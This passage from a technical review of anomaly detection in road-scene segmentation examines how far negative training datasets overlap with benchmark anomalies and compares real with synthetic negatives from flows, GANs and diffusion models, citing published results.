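The formula also assumes that results for each type are the same in use as in the test. "Uncovered" is a broad type, and A's 75% is an average over whichever uncovered anomalies the test contains. If the test has no examples of a type, π_k is zero and the score gives no information about AUROC_k. Suppose 20% of the anomalies in use are of such a type and the rest follow the test mix. A's AUROC in use could then be anywhere from 76.6% (if every anomaly of the new type scores below every inlier) to 96.6% (if every one scores above every inlier).

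## Overlap between negative datasets and benchmark anomalies

The share of a benchmark's test anomalies that the training negatives cover depends on how closely the two resemble each other. This resemblance can arise in five ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Form of overlap | Example | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Same images | One photograph is in both the negatives and the test set | Duplicates that a search can find, and a lower score once they are gone |
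| Same object classes | Both sets contain dogs | Matching class lists, and worse detection of dogs after retraining without them |
| Same production method | Both sets contain objects cut out of one photograph and pasted into another | Better results on pasted objects than on real objects of the same kind |
| Selection by test score | A developer tries several negative datasets and keeps the one that scores best | A lower score on new anomalies collected in the same way |
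| Pretraining | The network saw many dogs before it learned to segment streets | Better detection of things common in the pretraining data, even without training negatives |

Training and test datasets with no photographs in common can still contain the same kinds of object. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, trained a detector on COCO images and tested it on street scenes with foreign objects. They stress that the detector had seen none of the test objects, because the datasets are disjoint and were designed for different purposes. They acknowledge that the dogs in the test data look somewhat like the cats in their negatives, but COCO also has a dog class.

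### The construction of the road benchmarks

In *Fishyscapes*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) created Fishyscapes Static by overlaying objects from Pascal VOC on street images from the Cityscapes validation set. They used the 12 Pascal classes that they considered absent from Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. Sizes and positions are random, except that mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. They also processed the objects to match the look of Cityscapes.

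Fishyscapes LostAndFound contains real obstacles, filmed on German streets and in car parks with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues labeled the rest of each scene and removed sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes includes both. Most of the remaining objects are small.

Blum and colleagues foresaw the problem of overlap. They argue that if the inliers and the test anomalies are both public, a benchmark cannot show whether a detector separates inliers from everything else or only from those anomalies. They therefore kept the main test sets hidden, which prevents training on the test images, but their paper publicly lists the Pascal classes. When they trained detectors with outliers, they avoided Pascal VOC and used Cityscapes pixels outside the 19 classes. They also planned to update a third dataset, Fishyscapes Web, with new objects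 from the internet every three months, but Zhao, Li and Guo report in *From Pixel to Mask* (2025) that it has had no updates since August 2022.

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs. Its RoadAnomaly21 dataset has 100 web images showing 26 types of anomaly, mainly animals and unusual vehicles. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images showing 31 types of obstacle on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues keep the labels private but allow participants to train on outlier data. They warn that researchers could still design methods that overfit to the benchmark.

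### Which classes the datasets share

COCO remains a common source of negatives. For example, *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it together with Cityscapes. The table below compares the names of typical test anomalies with the names of COCO's 80 object classes, the classes in the widely used 150-class version of ADE20K, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

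| Test anomalies | COCO | ADE20K | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: the 12 Pascal classes | All 12 | All 12, with the six animals in one class | All 12, many as several narrower classes |
| LostAndFound: boxes, toys, car parts | Teddy bears | Boxes, toys | Cartons, crates, teddy bears, car wheels |
| RoadAnomaly21: animals, unusual vehicles | Ten kinds of animal | One "animal" class | About 400 kinds of animal, and vehicles such as tractors |
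| RoadObstacle21: stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps | Teddy bears | Toys | Teddy bears, dog sleds |

Premise 2 therefore holds for Static at the class level, whichever of the three datasets supplies the negatives. For the other benchmarks, the overlap is partial and depends on which dataset supplies them. For example, a detector trained with negatives from ADE20K may have seen many boxes, but COCO has no class for boxes.

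Shared class names are only a rough guide to visual resemblance. SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomalies include a leopard on a dirt road, and although COCO has no leopards, the animal looks somewhat like COCO's cats. Grcić and colleagues tested their method on aerial photographs of Brasília, where the anomalies were boats and harbours. ADE20K contains boats, but they did not help much. The method had an AP of 38.4% with ADE20K negatives and 44.1% with synthetic ones. Grcić and colleagues point out that the pasted objects have a different camera perspective from the aerial images.

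How often a class appears among the negatives also matters. ImageNet-1K has more than 100 dog breeds but only one class for cartons, so a randomly chosen negative is over 100 times as likely to show a dog as a carton. A comparison of class names would count both as covered, but the detector trains on far more images of dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* notes that little research has examined how the choice of outliers affects detection.

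### Comparing Static with LostAndFound

The benchmark table of Grcić and colleagues is the main published evidence that this overlap affects road-scene scores. It includes the following results, in per cent:

| Detector | Real negatives | Static AP | Static FPR95 | LostAndFound AP | LostAndFound FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD Head | Yes | 96.8 | 0.3 | 31.3 | 19.0 |
| SynBoost | Yes | 72.6 | 18.8 | 43.2 | 15.8 |
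| NFlowJS | No | 52.1 | 15.4 | 39.4 | 9.0 |
| Embedding density | No | 62.1 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 47.2 |

OOD Head is the detector with a separate outlier output. NFlowJS, the researchers' own method, pastes generated patches into its training images. SynBoost compares each image with a reconstruction made from the predicted classes. Embedding density flags pixels whose internal features are unusual for the network.

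OOD Head's AP falls from 96.8% on Static to 31.3% on LostAndFound, but this drop alone is weak evidence that overlap with the negatives inflated the Static score. Anomalies make up 2.5% of scored pixels in Static but only 0.3% in LostAndFound, and the lower share reduces AP even if a detector works equally well on both. Embedding density, which uses no negatives, falls even more steeply.

Comparing detectors on the same test avoids this problem. OOD Head leads NFlowJS by 44.7 points on Static but trails it by 8.1 on LostAndFound. SynBoost leads NFlowJS by 20.5 points on Static but by only 3.8 on LostAndFound. OOD Head is also far ahead of NFlowJS on Static and behind it on LostAndFound when measured by FPR95, which does not depend on how common anomalies are. Premises 1 and 2 predict this pattern, but it has several other possible explanations.

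- **Pasting traces.** OOD Head trained on pasted objects, and Static consists of pasted objects. NFlowJS also trained on pasted patches, so pasting alone does not guarantee a high score. But its patches imitate street scenes and may carry fewer signs of a different camera.
- **Object size.** Small objects are harder for most detectors, whatever their class. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports results by size for three detectors on the Fishyscapes part of the OoDIS benchmark. Their AP was 18–20% on small objects and 53–61% on large ones.
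- **Architecture.** When Grcić and colleagues applied NFlowJS to a different segmentation network, its AP rose to 54.7% on Static and 43.7% on LostAndFound. This barely affects the gap on Static, but it is enough to move NFlowJS past SynBoost on LostAndFound.
- **Inlier data.** NFlowJS used only Cityscapes for the Fishyscapes tests. For SegmentMeIfYouCan, it trained on 25,231 images from three street datasets, whereas the detectors in the benchmark's original comparison used networks trained on Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images. Its lead over SynBoost on RoadObstacle21, 85.5% to 71.3%, may therefore owe something to the extra street images.

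Another table in the same paper compares detectors that all trained on the same inlier data, the Vistas street images. The test set consists of difficult driving scenes with Pascal animals pasted in. OOD Head had an AP of 34.9% and NFlowJS 30.2%, with margins of four to seven points. If resemblance to the negatives were the main reason for the 44.7-point lead on Static, we would expect a clear lead here too, since these are also pasted Pascal objects. The difficult backgrounds may partly hide the effect by causing false alarms in both detectors. Even so, the result makes it harder to attribute the whole gap on Static to shared classes.

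SegmentMeIfYouCan allows a comparison without any pasting. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk trained their detector on whole COCO images mixed with the street images, and the benchmark's photographs are unedited. In the original results, the detector's AP was 29 points above the next best detector's on RoadAnomaly21, which contains many animals, and 15 points above on RoadObstacle21. On a filtered version of the original LostAndFound test set, it scored 77.9%, while a method that uses no outlier data scored 83.0%. Its advantage was therefore largest where COCO covers the anomalies best. But it also led on RoadObstacle21, where few obstacles have a COCO class, so some of the benefit must extend beyond shared classes or come from other features of the method.

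The figures for OOD Head and SynBoost are now mainly of historical interest. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from the official test servers. Three detectors trained on pasted COCO objects, PEBAL, Mask2Anomaly and RPL+CoroCL, had an AP of 92–96% on Static and 44–55% on LostAndFound. The paper's own version of RPL, which mixes generated objects with COCO ones, blends them into the scene and changes the loss, reached 96.5% on Static and 71.4% on LostAndFound. Of the two benchmarks, only LostAndFound therefore still distinguishes the best detectors. These results do not isolate the effect of the negatives either, because the same detectors were not also trained without them for comparison.

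### Pasted objects in training and testing

A detector that learns to recognise pasting can score well on Static without recognising unfamiliar objects. In *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2018) already recognised that pasting artefacts and differences in imaging conditions could help a detector find pasted Pascal animals. For one of their test sets, they copied an object from a street image to a random place in the same image. The object was captured with the same camera and lighting as its surroundings and may belong to a known class, so a detector that flags it is probably reacting to its position or edges.

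COCO photographs look different from Cityscapes images, so a network can learn the shortcut of finding pasted COCO objects by their style. In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues used an image generator to give the COCO objects the style of Cityscapes before pasting them. This raised AP on the real objects in the LostAndFound validation set by 15.6 to 21.3 points, depending on the anomaly score.

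Both versions took their objects from COCO, so the gain came from how the objects looked, not from a better choice of classes. A detector trained on pasted objects may do poorly on LostAndFound partly because of how its negatives were made, even if their classes are suitable. The experiment lacks a test on Static, where learning to recognise a foreign style should do less harm and might even help.

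Changes to the test images can matter just as much. Between the March and June 2019 versions of Fishyscapes Web, Blum and colleagues changed how they blended objects into the scenes, adding motion blur and glow effects and adjusting the colours differently. The AP of embedding density fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while that of a detector trained on Cityscapes pixels outside the 19 classes rose from 52.9% to 56.8%. The objects also changed, but Blum and colleagues attribute the fall to the processing. Embedding density uses no negatives, so a detector can evidently be sensitive to how anomalies were pasted even if it never trained on pasted objects.

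### Outliers from a single source

Some experiments draw training and test anomalies from the same source by design. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) used Cityscapes pixels outside the 19 classes, such as strollers, wheelchairs and street stalls, as anomalies in both training and testing. The training outliers came from up to 2,965 images and the test outliers from 500 different ones, but both sets of images were taken with the same camera and contained many of the same kinds of object.

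OpenGAN, which trains on these real outliers together with generated ones, had an AUROC of 88.5%. A simple classifier trained on the real outliers alone reached 86.1%. Without real outliers in training, OpenGAN reached 70.9%, and the best of the other detectors reached 76.7%. These scores are fair estimates for a car that will meet the same sorts of leftover objects on similar streets, but a poor guide to how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of object, such as a leopard.

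Kong and Ramanan also ran an experiment with whole images that shows what happens when the source changes. The inliers were Tiny ImageNet photographs, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST or Cityscapes. They trained on outliers from one of these four datasets at a time and tested on all four. Averaging their AUROC figures gives the following percentages:

| Detector | Test outliers from the same dataset | Test outliers from another dataset |
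|---|---|---|
| Classifier using pixels | 99.9 | 51.2 |
| Classifier using network features | 99.1 | 89.3 |
| OpenGAN using network features | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| The same, without real outliers in training | 99.7 | 98.0 |

All four detectors would score almost perfectly on a benchmark whose outliers came from the same dataset as their training negatives, although the first is no better than guessing on outliers from elsewhere. Training on real outliers raised OpenGAN's AUROC by 17.6 points on Cityscapes but did not raise it on outliers from other datasets. However, the image task left little room for improvement, so the two results are not directly comparable.

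Leftover Cityscapes pixels can also make poor negatives for other road tests. In the SegmentMeIfYouCan results, a detector with an extra class for such pixels had an AP of 36.8% on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 28.0% for a basic confidence score without negatives. On the filtered LostAndFound set, the detector's AP was 4.4%, compared with 30.1% for the confidence score. The extra-class design may explain part of this poor result, since a similar design was also much weaker than OpenGAN in Kong and Ramanan's own test.

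### Selection by test score

A developer can fit a detector to a benchmark without training on anything that resembles its anomalies. Even when OpenGAN is trained without real outliers, the developer needs some to decide when to stop training, because the final version of the network works badly. NFlowJS has a temperature setting that controls how sharply its anomaly score responds to the network's outputs. On the public validation images for RoadAnomaly21, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered FPR95 from 40.0% to 19.8%. Grcić and colleagues used the better value in their comparisons, so real anomalies influenced their detector too, although no real anomalies served as negatives.

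If developers have tuned their detectors to public anomalies, scores should fall on hidden ones. Xia and colleagues report public and hidden scores for six earlier detectors trained on negatives. On LostAndFound, AP was 11 to 26 points lower on the hidden test set than on the 100 public validation images. On Static, five of the six did better on the hidden set. The drops on LostAndFound are consistent with tuning, but the hidden images come from different locations and may be harder. Regular updates to Fishyscapes Web could have provided better evidence, particularly if the pasting method had stayed the same.

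The reason for COCO's popularity is also unclear. Researchers might have settled on it because it produces high scores on these benchmarks, as Grcić and colleagues fear, or because it is free, large and supplied with object outlines, which make pasting easy. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which other negative datasets researchers tried and rejected.

### Pretraining and word lists

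A detector trained without negative examples may still have been pretrained on the test classes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* avoids outlier exposure by using CLIP without further training, but CLIP's training images almost certainly include many of the kinds of animals and objects in road benchmarks. OpenAI has not released those images, so outsiders can't search them for test images or count how often each class appears.

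Pretraining also affects conventional detectors. Mask2Anomaly trains on pasted COCO objects, but its network starts from weights learned on ImageNet, which already covers the 12 Static classes. Pretraining can produce features that make dogs easy to distinguish from roads and cars, even though it does not teach the network to flag dogs as anomalies. This could raise the scores of all the detectors in a comparison on familiar kinds of object, but it cannot explain why one beats another if they all start from the same weights.

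The label "training-free" is weak evidence that a detector has not seen the test classes, and papers sometimes misapply it. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* lists PEBAL as training-free in a ranking on RoadAnomaly, although PEBAL learns from pasted outliers.

Vision-language models also let developers specify anomalies by name, and the list of names can overlap with the test set. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* trains object detectors on street images with synthetic outliers from a fixed vocabulary. The paper identifies 20 classes in this vocabulary that overlap with benchmark anomalies. Nine are types of road debris, such as pylons, cardboard, styrofoam and tyres, that resemble the objects in LostAndFound and RoadObstacle. The other eleven are animals that appear in RoadAnomaly.

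When the researchers left objects of these 20 classes in the training images without marking them as outliers, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0% for one detector and from 29.3% to 20.1% for another. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend on how training treats the overlapping classes. But leaving the objects unmarked does more than remove the benefit of training on them as outliers, because it also teaches the detector to treat them as background.

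A better test is to remove the overlapping classes and retrain with the same number of images, as another ablation in the same paper does for synthetic outliers. No published study appears to have done this for dense detectors with real negatives from COCO, ADE20K or ImageNet. The class lists show that these datasets overlap with the road benchmarks, almost completely for Static, but it is still unknown how many points of a detector's score depend on that overlap.

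## Training on synthetic negatives instead

Developers can avoid real negative datasets by generating negatives from the inliers alone. These negatives contain no objects taken from a public collection, so they cannot share photographs or object classes with a test set. NFlowJS, the method by Grcić and colleagues in the Fishyscapes comparison above, takes this approach.

In the one-dimensional example, synthetic negatives could work well if they surrounded the inliers. Suppose the inliers follow N(0,1) as before, but half the negatives follow N(−3,1) and half N(3,1). The log-ratio becomes log cosh(3x) − 4.5, which rises in both directions from 0. The typical inlier at 0 scores −4.5, and the anomalies at −4 and 4 both score 6.8. Even the anomaly at 11, which the detector trained on uniform negatives missed, scores 27.8. On a line, however, the inliers have only two edges. An image consists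 of thousands of numbers, so its inliers have edges in a vast number of directions, and a generator has to find them from limited data.

### How NFlowJS makes its negatives

The generator is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image x into random noise z through steps that it can reverse exactly. Because each step is reversible, the probability density of any image is computable:

$$p_\gamma(x)=p(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,\qquad z=f_\gamma(x)$$

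Here p(z) is a normal density, and the determinant measures how much the flow stretches or compresses space around x. In one dimension, if z = x/2, the density at x = 2 is about 0.12, half the normal density at z = 1. To generate an image, the flow starts from random z and runs backwards. It can produce patches of any size, which suits anomalies that vary in size.

For most of the road experiments, training went as follows:

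1. Train the segmentation network on ordinary street images, and train the flow separately on small crops from them.
2. Generate a patch with sides of 16 to 216 pixels and paste it at a random place in a street image.
3. Train the segmentation network to classify the untouched pixels correctly and to make uniform predictions inside the patch.
4. At the same time, train the flow to give high density to the piece of street that the patch covered, and to generate patches that leave the segmentation network uncertain.

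Let x′ be the image with the patch, S the set of pasted pixels and x_c the covered piece of street. With weights θ for the segmentation network and γ for the flow, the joint loss is

$$L(\theta,\gamma)=-\sum_{ij\notin S}\ln p_\theta(y_{ij}|x')\;-\;\ln p_\gamma(x_c)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{ij\in S}\mathrm{JS}\big(U,\,p_\theta(\cdot_{ij}|x')\big)$$

The first term trains the segmentation network on the inlier pixels. The second trains the flow to generate patches that resemble the inliers. The third, in which U is the uniform distribution over classes, trains both networks. It makes the segmentation network's predictions inside the generated patch more uniform, and it pushes the flow away from patches that the segmentation network classifies confidently. (The paper writes separate losses for the two networks and adds them, so the third term appears twice, which has the same effect as doubling λ.)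 Together, the second and third terms should leave the generated patches near the edge of the inlier distribution, but this is not guaranteed, because the segmentation network can lower the third term without any change in the flow.

Detection does not use the flow. It scores a pixel as more anomalous the closer the pixel's prediction is to uniform, measured by the same divergence as in training. Scoring adds only 7.8 milliseconds to the 46.5 that the segmentation network takes to process a two-megapixel image.

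### Why Jensen–Shannon divergence

Outlier exposure in effect minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction. When a flow generates the negatives, some patches contain pieces that look just like road or sky, so the network classifies them confidently and correctly. KL divergence has no upper limit and penalises those pixels heavily, which can teach the network to be uncertain about real road and cause false alarms.

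The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average M:

$$\mathrm{JS}(U,p)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(U\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(U+p)$$

The JS loss can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a network with 19 classes puts 99% on "road" and splits the rest evenly among the other classes. The KL loss is 4.2 and the JS loss is 0.56. If the probability of "road" increases to 99.9999%, the KL loss rises to 12.9, but the JS loss rises only to 0.59.

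The slopes of the losses matter more than their values because the slopes determine how training changes the network. As the probability of "road" rises from 50% to 99%, the slope of the KL loss with respect to the network's raw output for that class roughly doubles, while the slope of the JS loss falls to about a fifth of its starting value. Under JS, patches that the network confidently classifies as ordinary street therefore have little effect on training. The drawback is that a useful negative would also have little effect if the network confidently misclassified it as road.

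### Why a flow

Earlier methods generated negatives with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, classifies as real. Grcić and colleagues argue that a generator can achieve this without producing varied images. It might produce only convincing images of road, a failure known as mode collapse.

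Such omissions raise a flow's loss because the loss includes −ln p_γ for every kind of inlier patch. If half the inlier patches show road and half show buildings, the choice between them adds an average of 0.69 to the loss of a flow that generates both equally often. It adds 4.6 if the flow generates buildings once in 10,000 samples, and this amount grows without limit as the share of buildings approaches zero. This gives a reason to expect negatives near every kind of inlier, but no reason to expect them in every direction away from the inliers.

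The ablations support both choices. The table gives average precision in per cent on the public validation images of the two SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets.

| Version | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.3 | 95.8 |
| JS loss, scored by largest class probability | 63.0 | 96.1 |
| KL loss, scored by largest class probability | 57.5 | 95.1 |
| Flow not trained beforehand | 61.4 | 94.9 |
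| GAN in place of that flow | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| Neither network trained beforehand | 56.9 | 90.5 |

Replacing Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence with Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence in training improved results on RoadAnomaly21 by 5.5 points, but using JS for the anomaly score barely changed average precision. Using the GAN lowered results by 5 points on one dataset and 14 on the other.

*Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2020) had already compared the two generators on whole images, using an earlier version of the method with the KL loss. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and house numbers as outliers, training on the flow's samples gave an AUROC of 83.0%, compared with 46.2% for the GAN's. On two other test sets, the flow's AUROC was 13 and 26 points higher. But the classifier trained without negatives scored only 40–46%, which is below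 chance and far below the usual results for CIFAR-10, so these gaps may be due as much to the weak baseline as to the generators.

The same paper tested whether patches of random noise could serve as negatives. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, average precision was 3.9% without negatives, 4.9% with noise patches and 6.8% with patches from the flow. Raising the temperature of the predictions then increased the flow result to 16.5%, a larger gain than the negatives had brought. The paper gives no result for the higher temperature without negatives, so it is unclear how much the flow contributed to the 16.5%.

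### Real and synthetic negatives on the same tests

Three papers allow comparisons where the main difference is the source of negatives. WD-Pascal is the set of difficult driving scenes with pasted animals, and StreetHazards contains scenes from a driving simulator. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | AP, real | AP, synthetic | FPR95, real | FPR95, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WD-Pascal | 33.8 | 30.2 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
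| Aerial images of Brasília | 38.4 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| StreetHazards, DenseHybrid | 23.8 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, UNO | 74.8 | 56.4 | 2.7 | 55.1 |
| Fishyscapes Static, UNO | 95.8 | 91.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| RoadAnomaly21, UNO | 96.3 | 96.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| RoadObstacle21, UNO | 93.2 | 89.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

On WD-Pascal, the detectors trained with synthetic and real negatives are effectively tied, as each figure has a margin of three to six points. Both are far ahead of the same kind of detector trained without negatives, which has an AP of 5.0%. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the detector with real negatives used the KL loss. Grcić and colleagues give ADE20K as the source of those negatives, but the detector's AP is identical to the one Bevandić and colleagues had reported for ImageNet crops.

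The aerial experiment is a cleaner comparison, because the two detectors differ only in their negatives. The researchers trained on 2,840 images with 12 inlier classes and tested on 184 images with boats or harbours. Synthetic negatives were better on every measure, including AUROC (97.8% against 96.5%). Objects from ADE20K added only three points to the 35.1% AP of a detector trained without negatives. But synthetic negatives are not always better, since a detector trained on GAN images had an AP of 31.7%, lower than with no negatives. The test covers two related kinds of anomaly in one city, and the paper gives no error margins for it. It also doesn't show whether real objects cut from other aerial photographs would have done as well as the flow's patches.

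On StreetHazards, by contrast, real negatives did better in a 2023 paper by Delić and colleagues, who trained a small, fast segmentation network. For DenseHybrid, the method that adds a density estimate to the score, training with objects from ADE20K beat training with patches generated by a flow by seven points. NFlowJS reached an AP of only 12.1% with this network, but 22.2% with the larger network that Grcić and colleagues used. The best result for a detector trained on real negatives was 19.7%. Changing the network can therefore matter more than changing the negatives.

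The last four rows come from the 2024 paper by Delić and colleagues, whose UNO score adds uncertainty to the probability of an extra class for negatives. Both versions used the same large network, and the real negatives came from ADE20K. The gap is negligible on RoadAnomaly21 but 18 points on LostAndFound, where the FPR95 of 55.1% means that more than 5% of the anomalous pixels score below a large share of the inliers. If shared classes alone explained the advantage of real negatives, we would expect a clear gap on RoadAnomaly21 too, since many of its anomalies are animals and ADE20K contains animals. However, both scores on RoadAnomaly21 are above 96%, which leaves little room for a gap.

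Results on whole-image tests are also mixed. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, UNO had an AUROC of 94.9% with real negatives and 91.3% with synthetic ones on anomalies close to the inliers, and 97.6% and 92.6% on more distant ones. With 200 ImageNet classes as inliers, real negatives gave a higher AUROC on close anomalies (85.1% to 81.2%) but a lower one on distant anomalies (89.6% to 92.5%). In the same comparison, all five detectors trained on real negatives scored below 90% on the distant anomalies, while eight of the ten others scored above 90%. This agrees with the finding of Wang, Vaze and Han that real negatives can hurt detection when the inliers are already broad. It is weaker support for generating negatives with the flow, since several detectors that used no generated images did as well or better.

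### Whether the bias disappears

A detector trained on synthetic negatives can still specialise in them. In 2020, Grcić and colleagues wrote that their approach avoids any bias from the choice of a negative dataset, which is true in the narrow sense that they choose no such dataset. Delić and colleagues provide the best evidence of this specialisation, because they report the two parts of the UNO score separately. The table shows AP in per cent on validation images.

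| Score | Negatives | LostAndFound | Static | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for negatives | Real | 69.0 | 92.6 | 80.4 |
| Extra class for negatives | Synthetic | 26.6 | 73.9 | 54.2 |
| Uncertainty | Real | 74.1 | 72.1 | 66.2 |
| Uncertainty | Synthetic | 71.9 | 95.7 | 70.4 |
| Sum of both | Real | 81.8 | 98.0 | 88.5 |
| Sum of both | Synthetic | 74.5 | 96.9 | 82.4 |

The extra class learns to recognise the flow's patches, which real anomalies do not closely resemble. Its FPR95 is 61–91% with synthetic negatives, compared with at most 20% with real ones. The first premise of the argument therefore still holds for synthetic negatives, but the second changes because the training negatives now cover almost none of the test anomalies. As a result, the benchmark score more closely reflects performance on unfamiliar anomalies, though the detector is still not a general one.

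Uncertainty, by contrast, worked better with synthetic negatives on two of the three test sets, including by 24 points on Static. Patches near the edge of the inliers seem to be useful training data for a detector that relies on uncertain predictions, even though the patches resemble no real object.

The position of the synthetic samples relative to the inliers is critical. If a flow only imitated the inliers, and did so perfectly, p_neg would equal p_in and the ideal detector would output one half for every input. Delić and colleagues came close to testing this in 2023, when they trained a flow on likelihood alone, without the term that pushes it away from the inliers. A separate outlier output trained on the flow's patches had an average precision (AP) of 3.8%, compared with 22.5% for the same output trained on ADE20K objects. An output trained on such patches can succeed in training only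 by finding flaws in them or traces of pasting, and neither helps it detect a real object such as a crate.

The opposite failure could occur in UNO if everything were trained at once. The flow could end up generating one easily recognisable kind of patch, which the classifier would confidently assign to the extra class. The 2024 paper therefore first trains the flow against only the K known classes, then freezes it and trains the classifier to recognise the extra class.

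Grcić and colleagues acknowledge that their patches vary less than the images in ImageNet or COCO. The patches for street scenes resemble road, sky, cars and buildings, and those for aerial images resemble lakes and forests. Few contain whole objects, so the network may learn little from them about compact things with clear outlines, such as the boxes in LostAndFound. A detector trained with these patches also still depends partly on real images of other things, since the segmentation networks in the 2020 and 2023 papers started from weights trained on ImageNet.

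### Negatives made from features

Another approach generates negatives as feature vectors inside the network instead of as images. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each class's feature vectors follow a normal distribution with its own centre and a spread shared by all classes. It draws 10,000 vectors per class, keeps the least likely one as a negative, and trains the network to separate these negatives from real feature vectors.

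These negatives stay very close to the inliers. With 1,000 independent feature dimensions, each scaled by its spread, the least likely of 10,000 draws is only about 9% further from the centre than a typical one. If the real features are skewed, or if one class spreads more widely than another, a vector with low likelihood under the model may be an ordinary inlier. Anomalies can also have features close to the centre of a known class, and negatives at the edge don't help the detector find them.

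Du and colleagues nevertheless nearly matched real negatives in one test, where the detector finds objects from the 20 Pascal VOC classes and the anomalies came from COCO. AUROC was 88.7% (±1.2 points) for VOS and 90.2% for outlier exposure with negatives from OpenImages. The researchers removed overlap between those negatives and the inliers, but the negatives could still resemble COCO, which is also a collection of everyday photographs. If that resemblance helped outlier exposure, it helped only a little. Using random vectors as negatives reached 86.0%, so much of the benefit did not depend on the normal model. In NFlowJS's ablation on road scenes, VOS-style features had an AP of 56.7% on RoadAnomaly21 and 81.8% on RoadObstacle21, about the same as negatives from the GAN and well below those from the flow.

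*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a newer method, explicitly assumes neural collapse, the tendency of features late in training to cluster tightly around class centres that are all equally far from the overall centre. It creates negatives by averaging the features of inliers from two different classes. With 100 classes, the midpoint between two class centres is only about 70% as far from the overall centre as either of them. BootOOD trains the network to give these averaged features small norms and inlier features large ones.

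The method targets anomalies close to the inliers, and its main results cover only those. On CIFAR-10, scoring images by feature length gave an AUROC of 92.4%. On CIFAR-100 the same score gave 43.1%, worse than chance, so real anomalies there did not have the short features that the method trained the network to produce for anomalies. Scoring by the spread of the predictions still reached 83.1%.

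### Negatives made with diffusion and language models

Much recent work generates whole images with diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by text. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes one such method, Dream-OOD, which learns where the inlier classes lie in a space of text representations, samples unlikely points there, and uses a diffusion model to turn them into pictures. The method depends on the diffusion model's training data, although that source presents it as needing only the inlier images and their class names. Stable Diffusion, the usual choice, was trained on a vast number of captioned pictures from the web, which include most things a benchmark might use as an anomaly.

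Synthetic negatives can still contain objects from the image generator's training data. In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) represent each training image by a vector that replaces a word in Stable Diffusion's prompt. They then model the region that each class occupies and generate images from vectors sampled at its edge. For the CIFAR-100 class "leopard", one result is a leopard-print boot. CIFAR-100 has no boots, so the boot came from the diffusion model's training. Training a detector on this image gives it a boot as a negative example, just as if its developer had taken one from ImageNet.

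NCIS, the method of Doorenbos and colleagues, accepted 10.8% of anomalies on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 inliers, compared with 40.3% for Dream-OOD. Part of the gain came from how the generated pictures were shrunk to CIFAR size rather than from their content. In an ablation, changing only the shrinking method reduced the share of accepted anomalies from 48.8% to 33.5%. In a later version, mixing two shrinking methods in training reduced it from 18.6% to 12.8%. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to low-level image statistics than to meaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues warned about this resizing shortcut, which can raise a benchmark score if the test anomalies were resized in a similar way to the negatives. Mixing methods for the negatives may not prevent that, since every negative still carries some trace of resizing.

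Results with 100 ImageNet classes as inliers are more modest. NCIS accepted 33.9% of anomalies and Dream-OOD 38.8%. On photographs of textures, NCIS accepted 44.8%, while a detector that uses no negatives and measures the distance to the nearest training features accepted 12.9%. Training on odd versions of familiar objects apparently does little to help a network recognize surfaces without objects as anomalies, and training on real negatives leaves similar gaps.

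Methods from 2025 differ mainly in how they steer the generator. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the inlier features closest to the border between two classes, pushes them across it and turns them into images. This cut the share of anomalies accepted on CIFAR-100 from 40.3% with Dream-OOD to 10.7%. *Dream-Box* (2025) replaces objects in a scene one at a time with generated ones that are deliberately kept similar to the originals. *GOOD* (2025) uses an existing classifier to guide the diffusion model towards sparse regions, but acknowledges that the model's own training may limit the variety of the results.

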